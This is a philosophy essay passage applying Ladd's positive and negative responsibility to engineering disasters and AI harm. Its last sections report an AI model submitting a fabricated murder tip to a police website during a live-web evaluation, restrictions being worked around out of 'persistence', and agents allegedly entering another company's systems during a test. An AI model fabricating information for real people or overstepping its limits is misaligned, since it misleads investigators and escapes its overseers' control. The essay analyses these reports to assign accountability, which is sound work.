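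A little polling evidence supports the same side. The excerpts from Perrow's 1999 edition mention research by William Freudenburg, who found that the best predictor of a person's concern about risk and environmental damage was how far that person held large organisations accountable. This is only a correlation, and worrying about a risk is not quite the same as caring about other people, but the finding still fits badly with the idea that blame drives out concern. Ladd's complaint is strongest against parties who accuse others to clear themselves, as Union Carbide and the government did, and much weaker against the people they harmed.

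### The *Columbia* and the engineers of Bhopal

Murata applies the idea of civic virtue to a different disaster, the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, minutes before it was due to land. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and damaged the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film once the shuttle was in orbit, worked through a holiday to assess it, and tried three times to get pictures of the wing. Managers turned them down. Foam had hit earlier shuttles that returned safely, so the managers treated it as an accepted risk. The engineers had to prove that the flight was unsafe, when normally someone has to prove that it is safe. One of them, Rocha, wrote an email quoting a NASA motto about speaking up when something is not safe. He printed it out and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he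 did not want to jump the chain of command.

Murata is troubled that engineers were supposed to have learned this lesson already. Engineering ethics textbooks present the 1986 *Challenger* explosion as the story of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold and whose managers went ahead anyway. Murata prefers the account of the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who found that over many flights engineers and managers had come to accept more and more damage to the seals, because each safe return seemed to show that the damage was tolerable. She called this the "normalization of deviance". Murata concludes that professional ethics is too narrow to stop such a drift. He recommends civic virtue, which he describes as sensitivity to danger and "a healthy fear of failure", and he wants managers, Congress and the White House to have it as well as engineers.

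The *Columbia* is an awkward case for this recommendation, because the engineers had the virtue. They worried about the crew and did a good deal about it. Ladd's duty to speak would have required Rocha to send his email, but managers had already refused the pictures, and one more message might not have changed their minds. By Ladd's own test of power, the managers' failure of concern was the worst, because they could have asked for pictures through the proper channels and chose not to.

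Unlike Ladd, Murata extends civic virtue to organisations, but much of what he wants from NASA does not require it to be a moral agent. A formal organisation can adopt a rule that operations must be proved safe without caring about anyone. But Murata quotes Vaughan's warning that more guidelines may increase risk by giving people a false sense of security. So someone has to keep fearing an accident and refuse to waive the rule when the schedule slips. Ladd can accept all of this and still say that this must be a person rather than the organisation.

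Perrow had a different objection to Vaughan, which is also relevant to Murata and Ladd. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, managers told worried engineers to take off their engineering hats and put on their managerial ones. Perrow saw this as an exercise of power. "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power", he wrote in the 1999 edition. If responsibility is spread over a whole culture, the few people who overruled the others may receive too little blame. Ladd can avoid this only by taking his own point about power into account whenever he says that everyone is responsible.

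Pariso finds that the engineers at Bhopal mostly acted ethically. This is compatible with Perrow's view that designers made large mistakes, because a conscientious engineer can make a bad mistake, or give good advice that nobody takes. The changes Pariso calls for also go well beyond the engineers themselves. Their profession would have to support those who act well, and societies would have to use regulators and courts to give companies the right incentives.

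Ermer (2008), in *Understanding Technological Failure*, gives a reason why individual conscience is not enough. Besides personal wrongdoing and the limits of human foresight, she blames disasters on "societal evil", such as the pressure to cut costs or to put risks on people with little political voice. This evil results from many individual choices, but hardly any individual can control it, so people have to address it partly through politics. If so, civic virtue will often mean taking part in planning meetings rather than whistleblowing. The municipal officials who objected to the Bhopal unit in 1978, six years before the leak, did roughly what Ladd asks of a citizen. But the state government wanted the investment and the jobs, and it had the power to overrule them.

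## What does Ladd's view imply for computers and for harm done by AI?

Ladd applied his distinction between negative and positive responsibility to computers in "Computers and Moral Responsibility: A Framework for an Ethical Analysis," published in 1989, two years before the Bhopal essay. The paper appeared in *The Information Web*, Carol Gould's collection on the ethics of computer networks. Charles Dunlop and Rob Kling included it in a 1991 anthology, as Mitcham (1995) records in *Bibliography (Computers, Information and Ethics)*.

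Ladd held that high technology raises new kinds of moral problems, so philosophers cannot simply apply their existing categories. Moor (1985) had similarly written that computing often leaves people without a policy, and that a "conceptual vacuum" often underlies the missing policy.

### The framework of 1989

Ladd wrote that computers had created "new vices and new virtues", along with new institutions and new ways of helping and abusing people (pp. 210–11). In one early case, a programmer experimenting with a worm, a piece of code that copies itself, released it on the internet, where it spread much faster than he had expected. Hardly anyone had experience of worms at the time, so there was no clear standard for what a careful programmer would do. Negligence means falling below such a standard, so it is hard to say whether he was negligent. But he could have thought about the people whose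 machines his program would reach, and on Ladd's positive concept he was responsible for doing so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* quotes Ladd's main claim about how responsibility is shared: "One person's being responsible does not entail that other persons are not also responsible" (p. 213). He added that responsibility is more often "indirect and remote" than direct. This applies to computing, where a programmer may never meet the people her program affects and may have left the company years before the program harms someone.

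Ladd also wanted people to assume, after a failure, that someone is responsible "no matter how difficult it may be to determine" (p. 216). He can hardly have meant that someone is always guilty, because he rejected an account of responsibility centred on blame, although the assumption does resemble the hunt for a culprit that he criticised in the Bhopal essay. The assumption is useful because it stops people from dismissing a failure as "computer error". He also warned that talk of collective responsibility can hinder improvement if nobody investigates what went wrong, so he saw at least part of the danger in saying that everyone is responsible.

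### Can the computer be responsible?

Ladd called it "a bit of an anthropomorphic nonsense" to hold systems morally responsible, "whether they be technological or social" (p. 218). A corporation is a social system, so the remark repeats his 1970 conclusion and makes it more likely that he still held that view when he wrote about Bhopal.

Ladd thought people blame computers anyway because a program seems to take over a person's responsibility along with his work, as when a bank replaces the clerk who used to refuse loans with a program. He considered this an illusion, since somebody decided to use the program and can still change that decision. IAI's *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* similarly criticizes the current vocabulary of AI, in which systems "learn" and "hallucinate" and are called companions.

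Other philosophers have been more willing to hold machines responsible. Daniel Dennett argued in 1997 that a computer could be morally responsible if it had beliefs about its own beliefs, which he thought the computers of the time lacked. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) starts from the common opinion that companies are moral agents and asks whether intelligent machines can then be responsible too. This question is hard to avoid for someone who agrees with Peter French that acting intentionally is enough for moral agency, but Ladd can avoid it because he denies that companies are moral agents.

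Ladd's 1989 remark needs more support now, because a current language model can explain at length why a lie would hurt a grieving family. Bernd Stahl argues that computers do not understand the meaning of the information they process, and Carissa Véliz calls them "moral zombies" because they cannot feel anything. But anyone who thinks a machine could reason about its own reasons can still hold Dennett's position. Little in Ladd's framework depends on who is right. One party's positive responsibility does not exclude another's, so a responsible machine would not relieve any person of responsibility. William Bechtel, who thought computers could be responsible for their decisions, agreed that people would still "bear responsibility for preparing these systems".

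Ladd accepted a role for computers in some decisions. He thought they were better than people at working quickly and accurately for long, unbroken periods, but worse at handling surprises that call for judgement. He held that people must remain able to step in and take back control where a computer error could be disastrous (p. 223).

People who are able to step in may fail to do so, partly because they trust a computer. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had an automated system for tracking aircraft and missiles, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military plane and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The encyclopedia's later entry of the same name, *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), reports that two warships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they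 thought its sophisticated system had given its crew information that they lacked. It was not their job to identify targets for the *Vincennes*, but they were in a position to speak. Ladd criticised this kind of silence in the Bhopal essay.

The 1989 chapter and the Bhopal essay both say that responsibility can be wide, indirect and free of blame. The essay adds Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which gives a reason that looking for one culprit may fail, and says that every citizen owes civic virtue. The chapter is more useful to someone who runs a dangerous system because it includes a definite requirement about human control.

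### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer patients with radiation. Over two years in the 1980s it gave massive overdoses to six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found errors in the software, too little testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about the machine's reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. They concluded that it was hard to blame any one person, since each failure might have been harmless without the others.

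Most of these were failures at somebody's task, so the negative concept applies to them. Someone should have tested the software better, and someone should have followed up the reports. But it also gives each person an excuse. The programmer can say that testing would have caught his error, and the testers can say that they did not write it. All of them can blame the operator who was at the controls.

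One operator testified that the machine produced many cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patients' safety. She had become used to ignoring them, so she failed to notice when the machine was set to give an overdose. Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone". They absorb the blame for an accident, somewhat as the front of a car absorbs a crash, although they had little control over the system.

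On the positive concept, one would ask who could have found out that patients were in danger and acted to protect them. The operator could have complained that the messages were useless. People who received the early accident reports could have done much more. They may not have known whether the fault lay in the software, the hospital or the operator, but they could have known that other patients were about to be treated with the same kind of machine. Anyone worried about those patients had a reason to stop the treatments right away, while someone who only wanted to establish fault could wait for proof.

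The tasks are still just as important, because the operator could not have found an error in the software by caring. The patients needed competent testing, and they also needed people who would treat a strange report as a warning even when their own work seemed fine.

### From Ladd to the responsibility gap

Donald Gotterbarn, who writes on the ethics of software, credited Ladd with the distinction and applied it to people who work in computing. He described a programmer assigned to write code that would raise or lower an X-ray device on a pole to the height a technician set. The programmer solved that problem but did not consider that a patient might be in the way. A technician later set the device to the height of the table while a patient was still on it, and the device crushed the patient to death.

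The programmer could say that he had done what he was asked. Gotterbarn thinks this defence comes from a "malpractice model" of responsibility, in which the only aim is to find the right person to blame. He thinks computing professionals have a duty to consider how their work will affect people, even if the law does not require it and nobody will ever hold them to account.

His version is easier to use than the one in the Bhopal essay because it applies only to a profession, not to all citizens, but it still needs a limit. No single programmer understands the whole of a large modern system, and it would be unreasonable to expect the makers of mobile phones to have foreseen every roadside bomb set off with one. Kirsten Martin proposes that a company is responsible for the ethical effects of its software in the settings it chooses to sell it for. A firm that sells judges a program for scoring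 defendants takes on a duty to understand what matters in a courtroom. This is close to Davis's view that people acquire responsibility by accepting it.

Helen Nissenbaum, another philosopher of computing, was more interested in institutions. In the 1990s she listed four obstacles to accountability: the problem of many hands, the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. She distinguished accountability from liability. Once a court has found someone to pay, it may let the others go, but accountability in her sense is non-exclusive, like Ladd's positive responsibility, so everyone connected with a harm can be answerable for their part in it. But she valued making people answer for what they did, while Ladd had dismissed accountability as a merely organisational notion. Her version seems better suited to companies,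 where managers are more likely to listen to a worried employee if they know they will have to explain themselves later.

In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", in which there may be nobody to blame. This is a more radical difficulty than having too many people to blame, as with the Therac-25. We normally excuse people for what they could not control or foresee. As machines become more complex and people can intervene less in what the machines do, it becomes less reasonable to hold anyone responsible for the results.

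Ladd's distinction helps with part of this. Matthias's argument concerns whom we can fairly hold responsible for what a machine has done, so it applies most directly to blame. It does not show that people no longer have reason to care about what the machine will do. A developer who cannot predict how a system will behave on a public website has a reason to be more careful about connecting it to one.

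A defender of Matthias could reply that Ladd tied responsibility to knowledge and power, so people with less of both should bear less responsibility. This reply works for someone who meets the machine only at the end, such as a clerk who has to read out its decisions, but much less well for whoever decided to switch it on. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven compare such cases with drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes but could have refused the drinks. They want designers and organisations to make sure that people can trace any outcome to at least one person who understood enough to answer for it.

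Positive responsibility can also have a gap. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci describe an "active responsibility gap", which exists when the people who design, control or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their "active responsibility" closely resembles positive responsibility. The idea of this gap usefully corrects Ladd, who wrote that good people are ready to embrace positive responsibility, because people who are ready to embrace it may still be unable to prevent harm. For example, a willing tester with forty systems to check by Friday may miss the dangerous one.

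Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders also wanted to stop the search "at any cost" for a human culprit. They proposed treating some artificial agents as accountable though not responsible, so that people could modify or delete a program that behaved badly, much as we correct a dog that has done damage. Deborah Johnson objected that this turns attention away from the people who made and deployed the program. Ladd would probably have agreed with her. Modifying a faulty program is sensible, but people still have to decide to do it and explain why the program was running.

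### A false tip in Philadelphia

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the model's assignment was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page had a form for people with information about a killing. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Claude's entry: "I may have information regarding this case." Claude then described seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

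The tip ended up among the site's spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic told the police that it had discovered the incident on 28 September. It notified them on 7 October and published a report two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Ladd did not write about this case, so what follows applies his distinction to it, starting with fault. According to ABC News, Anthropic's instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Whoever wrote the instructions failed to forbid this, and whoever approved the test let a model act on live pages that nobody had chosen. Perhaps no one could have predicted a false murder tip, but anyone could have predicted that some random webpages would have forms that go to people who need true answers. Because this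 general kind of mistake was foreseeable, there is not much of a responsibility gap here.

Claude itself is the other candidate for blame. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. This explanation does not seem to fit the Philadelphia tip, since no instruction clearly forbade submitting the form. Ladd would have refused to blame only the model, and Anthropic did not try to. The company said it was changing its training, and Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that Anthropic thought clearer limits in the tasks might have prevented some of the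 failures, but that clear instructions cannot be the only safeguard because vague tasks come up every day in real use.

Of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police, 72 passed before Anthropic discovered what had happened. Only people at Anthropic were in a position to look, since the police could not have been expected to find one false message in their spam and the public knew nothing about the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) refers to a report of 30 July on earlier cybersecurity incidents involving its models. That report gave people there a reason to look, and from then on anyone who knew that another test was running on live websites could have asked what it had been doing. If checking the records of that test was nobody's job, the negative concept hardly applies to those weeks, but the positive concept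 still applies to everyone who knew about the test.

Nine more days passed between the discovery and the call. Some of that time may have been spent checking the facts. But a detective could have been following up the tip in the meantime, and a short message saying "please ignore this" would not have required a finished investigation.

Citizens can exercise little civic virtue here without disclosure, because people outside a company can hardly worry about a test they have never heard of. Anthropic therefore did something Ladd's view requires when it published its report, and the people who wrote it deserve some credit. The report leaves out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This precaution is reasonable, but it limits what outsiders can check.

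### The case for clear liability

If everyone is responsible for harm done by AI, a developer can ask users to be vigilant and police departments to improve their spam filters, and pay for nothing itself. Ladd's test of knowledge and power counts against this, because people at Anthropic had nearly all of both in the Philadelphia case, but a moral test does not make anyone pay.

Ladd's own theory of organisations is a strong reason to want more than a moral test. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's, signed an agreement to police themselves, which President Trump called "morally binding". If Ladd was right in 1970, a formal organisation cannot be morally bound to anything. The agreement could morally bind the executives as individuals, but their companies would need a financial reason to prevent harm, which liability provides.

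Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for defective consumer software and for software that greatly affects society. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. This would suit AI systems well, since a victim is unlikely to find out which instruction or training run led to the damage. It would also make some of the blame-shifting pointless, because the company would have to pay no matter which employee made the mistake.

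It would have done little about the false tip, however, which caused no injury that a court could easily price. More serious incidents are a better test. ABC News reports that around the same time, OpenAI's agents allegedly entered the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, without permission during a cybersecurity test, and that a lawsuit followed. A court could at least ask what that intrusion cost and who should pay for it.

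Liability also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, since they have to pay for every one they reveal. NASA's reporting scheme for pilots avoided this problem by promising immunity. The law could address it by separating compensation from punishment. Developers would pay for the damage their systems do, regardless of fault, but would face additional penalties mainly for concealing an incident or reporting it late. Even so, a company can report only what somebody there has noticed, and that may depend on an employee reading the records of a test that seemed to have gone well.
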